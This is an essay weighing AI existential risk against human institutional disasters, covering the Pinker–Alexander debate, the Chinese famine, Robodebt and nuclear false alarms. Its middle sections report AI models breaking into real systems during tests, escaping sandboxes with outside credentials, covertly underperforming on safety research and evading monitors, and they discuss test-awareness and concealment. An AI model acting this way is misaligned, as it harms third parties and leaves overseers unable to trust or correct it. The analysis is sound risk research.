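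Alexander and Pinker agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, as Hollis Robbins notes in a satirical scorecard written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand (Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). Their underlying dispute is whether engineers design an AI system's behaviour, and can therefore foresee it, or discover it only after it emerges from training. If engineers design the behaviour, a murderous AI would be a bizarre mistake, but their good intentions guarantee much less if it emerges from training.

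Pinker first objects in his letter, as Kelly and Kaplan also do, that intelligence is not a single quantity. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually surpass people. He adds that in 2022, when GPT-3 could not reliably work out that two trophies and one more make three, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did.

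Alexander also cites research that finds a general factor of ability in rats and primates as well as people. He sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts.

Alexander's case is the stronger one in this dispute, but a correlation between abilities doesn't show what a system will use them for. A model that improves at translation and forecasting might become more obedient, less obedient or neither, so anyone arguing that such systems are dangerous also has to make a claim about their goals.

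### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Pinker argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that being smart is not the same as wanting something. In his view, people combine intelligence with a taste for power because competitive natural selection shaped them, and machines have no such history. He has mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on a 2022 Alignment Forum post, *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, quote that phrase with some exasperation. They suspect that he has never read about instrumental convergence or the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

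Pinker's own view is very close to the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence and goals are separate, a highly intelligent machine could have nearly any goal. Pinker concludes that there is no reason to expect that goal to be power, while Bostrom concludes that there is no reason to expect it to be what people want. Both conclusions depend on a further claim about where a machine's goals would come from.

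People who fear superintelligence can argue that it would seek power for any task that power makes easier, whether or not it enjoyed having power. This idea is called instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) says people rely on the idea far more than they should. Arepo, who admits to not being an expert, argues that they have defined it too loosely for it to predict much, and that it belongs to a class of armchair predictions with a very poor record. Arepo also criticises its use in explaining the attack on Hugging Face.

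Criticism of instrumental convergence is fair when people use the idea to explain particular events. If an agent takes access nobody gave it, that may be an example of instrumental convergence, or its training may simply have rewarded it for finishing jobs. It is hard to tell which from one incident. Instrumental convergence describes what a good planner would have reason to do, but people can find out how often real models do it only by measuring.

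### Can a designed system acquire drives?

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker compared evolved intelligence with designed intelligence. He suggested that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, creatures in an old American comic strip who are happy to be eaten.

According to Robbins, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its designers did not intend. It can generalise wrongly from its training, or find shortcuts to its rewards.

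A system can learn shortcuts even when its engineers make no obvious mistake. Suppose two coding systems each practise on 1,000 tasks, and an automatic grader gives a reward whenever a program passes a set of tests. The first system always tries to write a correct program, and it earns 900 rewards. The second does the same, but when it gets stuck it writes something that passes the tests without doing the job, and it earns 950. Training will favour the second system, although nobody wanted that behaviour. Any grader that sometimes rewards bad work creates the same incentive.

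A system can generalise wrongly even if its grader has no faults. If passing the tests and doing the job require the same actions on every practice task, both habits earn the same reward, and training doesn't favour either. The difference appears only when the system meets a task where the two require different actions, which may be after the company has sold it.

In this dispute, a goal is a result that a system reliably steers towards, whether or not it wants anything. A chess program has no feelings about winning but will still take an undefended queen. Robbins's Rand objects that a machine "wants nothing", which may be true but does little to settle whether it would pursue goals its makers did not intend.

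Engineers choose the structure of the network, the training data and what to reward, but they do not directly choose the finished behaviour. They are perhaps most like dog breeders, who decide which dogs have puppies and can expect gentle parents to have fairly gentle puppies. But breeders who selected for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

The comparison partly supports Pinker, because developers select for usefulness to people, which natural selection never did. There is therefore little reason to expect a trained system to start out with a primate's rivalries, though it may pick some up from human writing. The comparison also partly supports Alexander, because a breeder gets other traits along with the chosen one and often discovers them later. Developers can usually foresee how a system will handle ordinary requests, but they are much less able to foresee what it will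 do in situations its training did not cover, and a system with great power would probably meet many of those.

### Would a system that clever misread its instructions?

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker criticises the thought experiment of the paperclip maximiser, an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns people into them. He argues that such a machine would have to be clever enough to overpower humanity but too stupid to realise that its owner did not want this, since working out what people mean from context is part of being intelligent.

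Language models are a good argument against the older story in which a machine takes an order too literally. Any leading model asked for more paperclips would assume that the customer doesn't want to be killed in the process.

But understanding what somebody wants doesn't mean acting on it. A tax lawyer may know exactly what the legislature intended and still help paying clients get around it. Alexander made the same point about companies in 2018. MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue the wrong goals, which could happen even if it understood the right ones perfectly.

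Pinker's argument is still relevant to how likely unintended goals are. A system that understands people's intentions should be easier to train to follow them, because developers no longer have to spell out every exception, such as that it must not kill people while making paperclips. But they still have to make sure that training rewards doing what people meant, and graders can't always tell whether a system did that or only produced something that looked right.

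### Six steps to extinction

Pinker's November 2026 essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, begins with the darker ending of *AI 2027*. In that ending, a superintelligent AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved". It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills everyone once people become too much of an impediment. Pinker asks whether anybody can really believe this.

His main reason for doubt is the number of things that would all have to happen. They appear in 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the essay:

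1. Somebody builds a superhuman AI that can invent extraordinary weapons by itself.
2. The AI acquires the goal, or an intermediate goal, of killing every man, woman and child.
3. It hides this from the engineers who build, deploy, test and monitor it, and then escapes human control.
4. It gets the physical means to kill more than eight billion people, including those in remote villages, submarines and bunkers.
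5. It overcomes resistance at every stage from governments, armies, health services, defensive AI and everyone who wants to live.
6. It carries out the whole plan perfectly in a world full of surprises.

Pinker complained in 2023 that people who worry about AI pile one dubious assumption on another, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI as high as about 30 percent. Pinker later calculated that six steps would each need a probability of about 82 percent to multiply to that figure.

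The arithmetic is right, and it is a useful check against being convinced by a vivid story. But each 82 percent is the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. An AI that could invent such weapons and deceive its makers would be much more likely than an ordinary AI to complete the remaining steps. The steps therefore shouldn't all get the low probabilities they might seem to deserve separately.

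The second step is also stricter than it needs to be, since an AI could kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else. But nobody has good evidence that the second or third step has a probability anywhere near 82 percent. Those two steps concern unintended goals, and in 2026 AI companies published some evidence relevant to both.

### The break-ins: a reckless model or a badly set-up test?

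*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) assesses four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September. The models' instructions described the test environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

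Anthropic judged that its models' behaviour was misaligned. In its view, the models recklessly carried on with what they had taken to be simulated exercises, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

On the other reading, the people who set up the tests were at fault. They asked the models to break into computers and told them that none of it was real, but left a connection to the real world. The models did what they were asked to do. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, as one would expect if the models wrongly believed that the setting was not real.

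Both readings can be true. The misconfiguration let the models reach real systems, and without it no outside system would have been harmed. But it doesn't explain why the models carried on when the evidence suggested the systems were real. The owner of a server they entered has good reason to blame the company. Someone trying to predict how AI will behave should care more about the evidence the models discounted, because people will keep making mistakes of this kind.

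In an interview with Claire Lehmann of Quillette, the sceptic Jerry Kaplan calls the fear that AI systems will come alive, resent their exploitation and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense" (Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). On his view, then, the incidents cannot have been the start of an uprising. But he regards agents as more dangerous than chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but can't bite. His practical worries include cybersecurity and product liability. The break-ins involve both, since a company's product damaged strangers' property and somebody should have to pay for it.

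Kaplan is right that nothing in Anthropic's findings suggests resentment, but few of the researchers who expect catastrophe predict it. Most predict systems that pursue a task past the point where any sensible person would stop, and Anthropic's models did that on a small scale. The incidents therefore give modest support to the danger these researchers describe, while counting against the science-fiction version in which AI resents people.

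### Would engineers fix the faults as they appear?

Pinker expects engineers to deal with such problems as they usually do. In *Enlightenment Now* he described AI as a technology that people develop step by step, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. An AI with lethal aims would have to get past this process, which is why concealment is a separate step in his chain.

Some of Anthropic's results from November 2026 support Pinker. The company tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. Claude Mythos 5 had done so in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, and 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).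 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. The rate fell by more than nine-tenths between the two Mythos versions, as Pinker would predict, but the behaviour did not disappear.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks and varied the purpose stated in the instructions. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was supposedly for safety research, and about 16 percent when it was supposedly for making AI more capable. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

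These findings don't fit either man's picture neatly, because the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says that for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. But quietly doing bad work is much worse than refusing, because the people relying on the work don't know it's bad. An engineer who used such a model to check the next model's safety could mistake a poor check for a proper one.

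OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The company has not found its exact cause but knows that the gap grew during reinforcement learning. Nobody at OpenAI intended the behaviour, so it is a clear example of one that emerged from training. Pinker can fairly point out that people still noticed it and published the numbers.

Tests can also mislead when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that when the institute tested a pre-release version, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

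Suppose that researchers run 1,000 scenarios, and the model behaves well in all of them but considers in 960 that it might be in a test. If its suspicions don't affect its behavior, the results are strong evidence that it seldom misbehaves. If it behaves well only when it suspects a test, only the other 40 scenarios are informative, and 40 good results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7 percent. The institute's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it suspects a test, but the results look much less reassuring if it does.

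A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. *AI 2027* describes a hypothetical AI that behaves well because it might be under test, but in the break-ins, models did harm after people told them they were in a simulation. A model that treats everything as an exercise might be careless with real systems even if it has no hidden aims. More realistic tests would help with both problems, but a perfectly realistic test of a dangerous ability is also more likely to hurt somebody when it goes wrong.

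### What today's models can show about stronger ones

If the models in the break-ins failed mainly because a bad set-up misled them, a much more capable system should be better at noticing that its surroundings are real, and better engineering should prevent most of the remaining accidents. If they failed because training had taught them to value finishing the task over stopping, greater capability could make that habit more dangerous, because the system would find more ways to finish. We can't tell from four incidents with current models which explanation is right, and a real system might well improve in one respect while getting worse in the other.

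Pinker's confidence in testing depends on failures that people can survive and study. All the incidents of 2026 were of this kind. Anthropic could assess what its models had done because they did not hide it and could not prevent the assessment. A system capable of the third step in Pinker's chain might hide its actions and prevent people from assessing them. Alexander's side can't show that such a system would have dangerous goals, but Pinker can't rule them out by citing systems that engineers repaired, because those systems could not have stopped the repairs.

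Developers could strengthen Pinker's case by predicting, before they train a new model, which faults it will have and how often. If their predictions proved right over several generations of models, that would be good evidence that they understand what they are making, although the next model might still be different. Covert bad work rose between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and no exact cause has been found, which suggests that developers are not yet close to predicting faults this well.

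## What human failures have cost

Pinker and Alexander had to argue from small incidents because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by pursuing goals of its own. Human institutions have caused many catastrophes, so people who consider institutions the greater danger can argue from history. Their evidence ranges from a famine that killed tens of millions of people to nuclear alarms that caused no deaths.

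### The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961

In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The government merged farms into communes, closed the private grain markets and moved millions of farm workers into ironworks and city jobs. Mao promoted officials who backed the campaign and punished those who urged caution.

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how local officials responded by competing to report miraculous harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, or 45 kilograms from every square metre. All 22 provinces with figures for that year overstated their grain output. Jilin overstated its output the least, by 13 percent, while Sichuan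 reported double its real figure and Shandong four times its real figure.

The leaders in Beijing knew that officials were exaggerating the harvest, but not by how much. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture gave Mao what he thought was a cautious correction of 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. The actual harvest was about 200 million.

The government then based its policy on a harvest that did not exist. Mao proposed sowing less grain to rest the land, and the area sown fell by about a tenth in 1959. Net grain exports rose to 4.16 million tonnes, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s. The real harvest fell by 15 percent in 1959, yet the state took more grain than it had the year before. Bernstein's (2013) review of a collection of archival documents, *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, reports that officials seized 39.7 percent of the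 1959–60 crop and kept 28 percent after returning some to the villages.

Almost every channel that could have carried a warning had closed. Without grain markets, no rise in prices could reveal a shortage. Newspapers printed reports of record harvests. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial directors to report whatever would please their leaders, and to keep the true figures in case Beijing later asked for them. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false reports at a party meeting in 1959, Mao purged him and began a new campaign against "rightists". Local officials also intercepted letters. Bernstein describes a county party secretary in Guizhou who ordered the police to withhold 100 of them. One was to Mao about mass starvation, and the party official who wrote it was publicly humiliated and sent to hard labour.

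In October 1960 Mao received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people, or 14 percent of the population. Large-scale relief began in 1961. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine had killed about 15 million people by then.

### Ignorance, indifference and rigid quotas

To test whether the central government knew about the famine, Fan and colleagues compared Beijing's decisions about how much grain left each province with provincial officials' decisions about how much to sell back to villages. By 1959 at the latest, provincial officials were selling back more grain where the famine was worse, so they evidently knew about it. Beijing did not start favouring the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

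That is good evidence that provincial officials knew, but weaker evidence that Mao didn't. The pattern would look much the same if Mao had known about the famine and carried on. Archival records show Mao saying in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Bernstein considers this hyperbole, because Mao worried shortly afterwards about 25 million people at risk of starving. But Bernstein's earlier *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) holds Mao responsible. Mao had learned in 1958 that the campaign was starving people, condemned the practices that caused this, and then revived them after the clash with Peng. He may well not have known how many people were dying, but he had good reason to expect many deaths and had frightened off those who might have told him.

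The quotas were also badly designed. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had almost three times as much food per person as people needed to survive, but it was badly distributed among villages. Unusually for a famine, death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person.

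This happened because officials set quotas in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose, for illustration, that two counties have equal populations and each needs 65 units of grain to survive. The state expects one to grow 200 and the other 110, and plans to leave each with 100, so it sets quotas of 100 and 10. Then both harvests fall by a fifth. The first county grows 160 and has 60 left after meeting its quota, too little to survive, while the second grows 88 and has 78 left. Together they still have 138 units, enough for everyone. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 percent of the deaths.

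Fan and colleagues reply that quotas had not always been so rigid. When floods ruined crops in Hubei in 1954, the state cut its quota there from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million. They think quotas stopped adjusting in 1959 because Beijing no longer knew how large the harvests were. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since a quota based on last year's harvest does much more damage when the figure for that harvest is also false.

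Most estimates of the death toll from China's Great Leap Forward famine fall between about 15 million and 46 million. A few Chinese researchers argue for around 4 million, saying that migration and late registration distorted the population records. Estimates differ partly because researchers count deaths above a normal level, which they have to estimate from poor records. In a population of about 650 million, lowering the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand adds nearly two million deaths over three years. Even 15 million is more than half the direct deaths that modellers expect from a war with 100 nuclear warheads.

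### Robodebt and the spreading of responsibility

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has happened in a democracy, because elections and a free press force governments to act. Democracies still do serious administrative harm, though on a smaller scale, and it sometimes continues for years after newspapers report it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, introduced in 2015, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a government regulator's overview, explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". Officials took a person's annual income from tax records and assumed it was earned evenly through the year, although benefits depended on income in each fortnight. For example, a student might earn 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Averaging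 would give the student an income of 500 dollars in every fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden that income while claiming. The student would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based on income averaging alone until November 2019.

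The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. Its report has a section on checks and balances that might have stopped the scheme but did not or could not.

| Who might have stopped it | What happened |
|---|---|
| Government lawyers | Warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal to Cabinet said that no new law was needed |
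| The minister who took it to Cabinet | Did not ask why the earlier advice had changed, according to the inquiry; he rejects its finding that he allowed Cabinet to be misled |
| The appeals tribunal | Ruled against averaging in individual cases from 2017, but the department neither appealed nor stopped using it |
| The ombudsman | Investigated in 2017 without settling whether the scheme was lawful; the inquiry found that departments had misled the office |

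Each of these people or bodies handled only part of the problem, and each could assume somebody else had checked the rest. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Anthony Albanese, the prime minister when the inquiry reported, quoted its verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry also heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Global Government Forum's *Stark implications for Australian Public Service in wake of Robodebt report* (2023) notes that the inquiry found significant failings across the public service and among leading politicians.

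Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than sophisticated software, and officials trusted that arithmetic more than the people they accused. Britain's Post Office made a similar mistake with its Horizon accounting system. Between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people who ran local post offices, and a public inquiry saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Assigning responsibility has taken even longer than in Australia. In July 2026, the inquiry's chair said the remaining five volumes of the report were still some months from completion (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

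### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into the live American warning system, and screens at the air defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and the bomber command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

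The following June, the screens showed attacks again, and the number of missiles kept changing. The headquarters constantly sent test messages to check its communication lines. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip worth less than a dollar had started replacing some zeros with twos.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radar later showed no missiles. The system had registered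 sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov may have saved the world, as people sometimes say, but this is hard to establish. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. His reasoning would not have helped with an alarm like the American one of 1979, which showed the large attack that officers expected in a real war.

### Are such accidents normal?

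The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in ways that nobody fully foresees and events follow one another too quickly for people to step in. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the indicator light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it, so the operators thought it was shut.

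Other researchers, who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, were more hopeful. They argued that organisations can run dangerous technology for decades with very few accidents if they train people constantly, learn from mistakes and have backups for everything important. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of American nuclear forces. The lack of accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the hopeful theory, but Sagan found so many close calls that he mostly agreed with Perrow.

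During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

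Backups help most when they fail independently. Suppose two warning systems each give a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the alarms are unrelated, both systems will be wrong on the same night about once in 2,700 years. If one in a hundred false alarms has a cause that affects both systems, such as a fault in a shared computer, these shared causes alone will make both wrong about once in 270 years. The second system still helps a great deal, but much less than its designers would expect if they overlooked the shared causes.

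Defenders of redundancy can point out that it worked in 1979, when other sensors contradicted the screens, and that all these alarms ended without a launch. Sagan can point out that the safeguards caused some of the alarms. Both are right, but they disagree about whether a near miss is a success for the safeguards or a warning about them. It is probably both, though more depends on the last safeguard when the first ones fail more often.

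### Arms control and the Doomsday Clock in 2026

Nuclear dangers have grown in some respects since the end of the cold war. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used.

Nine days before the treaty expired, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists founded in 1945, moved its Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight. According to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), the clock has never been closer to midnight. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) explains that the magazine's Science and Security Board sets the clock each year after consulting a group that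 includes eight Nobel laureates. The Bulletin also counted military operations in three theatres in 2025 that took place "under the shadow of nuclear weapons".

The Doomsday Clock is a considered opinion expressed as a time, and nobody can convert its 85 seconds to midnight into a probability. It also covers climate change, AI and disinformation, so a move towards midnight need not mean that nuclear war has become more likely. The clock moves too slowly to follow a crisis. It stood at seven minutes to midnight both before and after the Cuban missile crisis, although the danger during the crisis was far greater than in an ordinary year.

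### Misinformation: rank and measured harm

Surveys of experts place misinformation among the world's worst dangers. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks misinformation and disinformation fifth among risks for 2026, with 7 percent of respondents choosing it as the top risk. Conflict between states over trade and finance came first, with 18 percent, and armed conflict second, with 14 percent. Misinformation ranks second for the next two years, down from first in the previous report, which drew on more than 900 experts, policymakers and business leaders, according to IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon* (2025). These rankings measure how worried respondents are, and people could be worried about something that does little harm.

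Researchers who measure exposure to misinformation are often less alarmed. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), a review in *Nature*, disputes three common beliefs: that the average person sees a lot of false content, that algorithms are mainly responsible, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarisation. It finds that exposure is low on average and concentrated in a small fringe of people who seek out such content. For example, Grinberg and colleagues found that 1 percent of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 80 percent of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 election.

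Low average exposure doesn't rule out serious harm, because a small fringe can start a riot or an outbreak of measles. Most of this research also comes from rich Western countries. Jennifer Allen and David Rand describe the disagreement in *Scientific American*, including a rival commentary in *Nature* that calls misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Their own research with Duncan Watts, one of Budak's co-authors, suggests that counting outright falsehoods may be the wrong way to measure the harm. They estimated how much Facebook posts reduced Americans' willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021. Misleading but mostly accurate stories, such as a report of a healthy doctor who died after vaccination, had about 46 times the effect of posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false, because far more people saw the misleading stories.

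Misinformation may have killed the most people recently through refusal of COVID-19 vaccines, but the estimates measure different things. One American study attributed about 232,000 deaths between May 2021 and September 2022 to people not being vaccinated, and another put the number of preventable deaths at about 319,000 over a different period. Both figures include people who went unvaccinated for other reasons, such as distrusting the government, having trouble getting time off work or thinking themselves safe. False claims would account for 23,000 to 32,000 deaths if they were decisive for a tenth of those who died, and 116,000 to 160,000 if they were decisive for half. A Canadian expert panel tried to isolate the effect of believing that COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated, and estimated that this belief caused at least 2,800 deaths in Canada over nine months of 2021.

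AI might make false claims more persuasive. In experiments published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make the models less accurate. In a *Nature* study that year, conversations with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. That is a large effect for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to take part and were attentive, whereas a campaign would first have to get uncommitted voters to talk to its chatbot.

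The evidence on AI-made campaign material is less dramatic. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them, such as when campaigns used AI to translate or improve their own messages. They also found that people could have made the deceptive examples cheaply without AI. Better and cheaper AI video could change that. A count of fakes also does not measure how many votes they changed in either direction.

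Laws against misinformation can also do harm. *Misinformed about misinformation*, a 2024 commentary, reports that some governments have used such laws against journalists, more than 120 of whom have been arrested or imprisoned since 2016. In China's famine, the deadliest false claims came from officials, who punished people for telling the truth, and a law that let officials decide what counts as false would have helped them do it.

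### What past survival can show

Human institutions have killed tens of millions of people in the Chinese famine and even more in the Second World War. They have not caused human extinction. After each disaster, enough people survived to change policy, hold inquiries and rebuild, though they often did so late.

This record is strong evidence that human failures are a serious danger now, but much weaker evidence about the worst that could happen. By 2026, the world had gone 77 years without a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. If the chance of such a war had been one in a thousand each year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been 93 percent. If it had been one in a hundred, the chance of avoiding war would still have been 46 percent. Surviving 77 years therefore favours the lower risk by only about two to one, although the higher risk is ten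 times as great.

Near misses add some information, but researchers would need to know how close each one came to war, and they can't rerun the 1983 Soviet false alarm with a different officer on duty. The risk of extinction is also hard to estimate from history, because people will always find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was tiny or they were lucky.

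## How the risks compare in numbers, and why the estimates differ

Nobody can calculate the odds of extinction from the historical record, so nearly all published figures are judgements by experts, forecasters or individual writers. For AI, they range from almost zero to almost 100%. Much of that range reflects real disagreement, but a surprising amount comes from people answering different questions.

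### The estimates side by side

In the table, "mass death" means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The survey figures are medians, except in the row for language researchers, which gives the share who agreed with a statement. The estimates from 2020 to 2023 are historical, because people made them before AI could prove theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove.

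| Date | Who answered | Event | By when | AI | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 10% | Nuclear war 0.1%, engineered pandemics 3%, all causes 17% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Nuclear war 0.07%, all causes 1% |
| 2022 | Specialists | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | Nuclear war 0.55%, all causes 6% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Mass death | 2100 | 2.1% | Nuclear war 4%, all causes 9% |
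| 2022 | Specialists | Mass death | 2100 | 12% | Nuclear war 8%, all causes 20% |
| 2022 | Language researchers | Catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | This century | 36% called it plausible | Not asked |
| 2023 | Authors of AI papers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit, or 100 years | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | Not asked |
| 2026 | Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | Mass death | 2100 | 2% | AI is about 30% of the total |
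| 2026 | Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | Mass death | 2100 | 10% | All causes 15% |
| 2026 | People at a summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% | No figure |

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, and attributed more of that risk to AI than to everything else combined. His figure for nuclear war is a hundred times smaller than his figure for AI, which makes sense only because he does not count a war as an existential catastrophe if the survivors recover.

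The 2022 rows come from a tournament held from June to October that year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together superforecasters and experts on the various dangers. The superforecasters ranked AI and nuclear war differently depending on the outcome. They thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. The specialists' rows are a weaker comparison because AI specialists judged AI, nuclear specialists judged nuclear war, and either group may overrate the danger it studies.

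The tournament ended before ChatGPT's public release, and its superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, as Williams points out. Overall, though, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the 38 shorter-term questions that the institute scored in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their record so far therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, although one estimate is eight times the other.

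The figure that is easiest to misuse comes from a 2022 survey of people who work on language technology, in which 36 percent agreed or weakly agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Respondents gave no probabilities, and they may have differed on whether a 1 percent chance counts as plausible. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a third of the field expected such a catastrophe, or that the field put its probability at a third.

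### What the 2026 panel adds

The most useful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and technologists, and the institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, the institute asked for estimates of the chance of mass death from AI and from any cause, so the two can be compared directly.

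The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers for two scenarios. In 2030, AI is a capable assistant to human workers if progress is slow, and matches or surpasses the best people at both intellectual and physical tasks if progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about 30 percent of the total risk of mass death this century to AI under slow progress, and about two-thirds under rapid progress.

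Subtracting the medians leaves about five percentage points for causes other than AI in both scenarios, though medians don't subtract exactly. The experts apparently did not expect powerful AI to make the other dangers much smaller. They also disagreed about what to count as AI risk. A nuclear war that began with a bad AI warning, for example, could be counted as an AI risk or a nuclear one. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, while others treated the main non-AI routes as substantial dangers in their own right.

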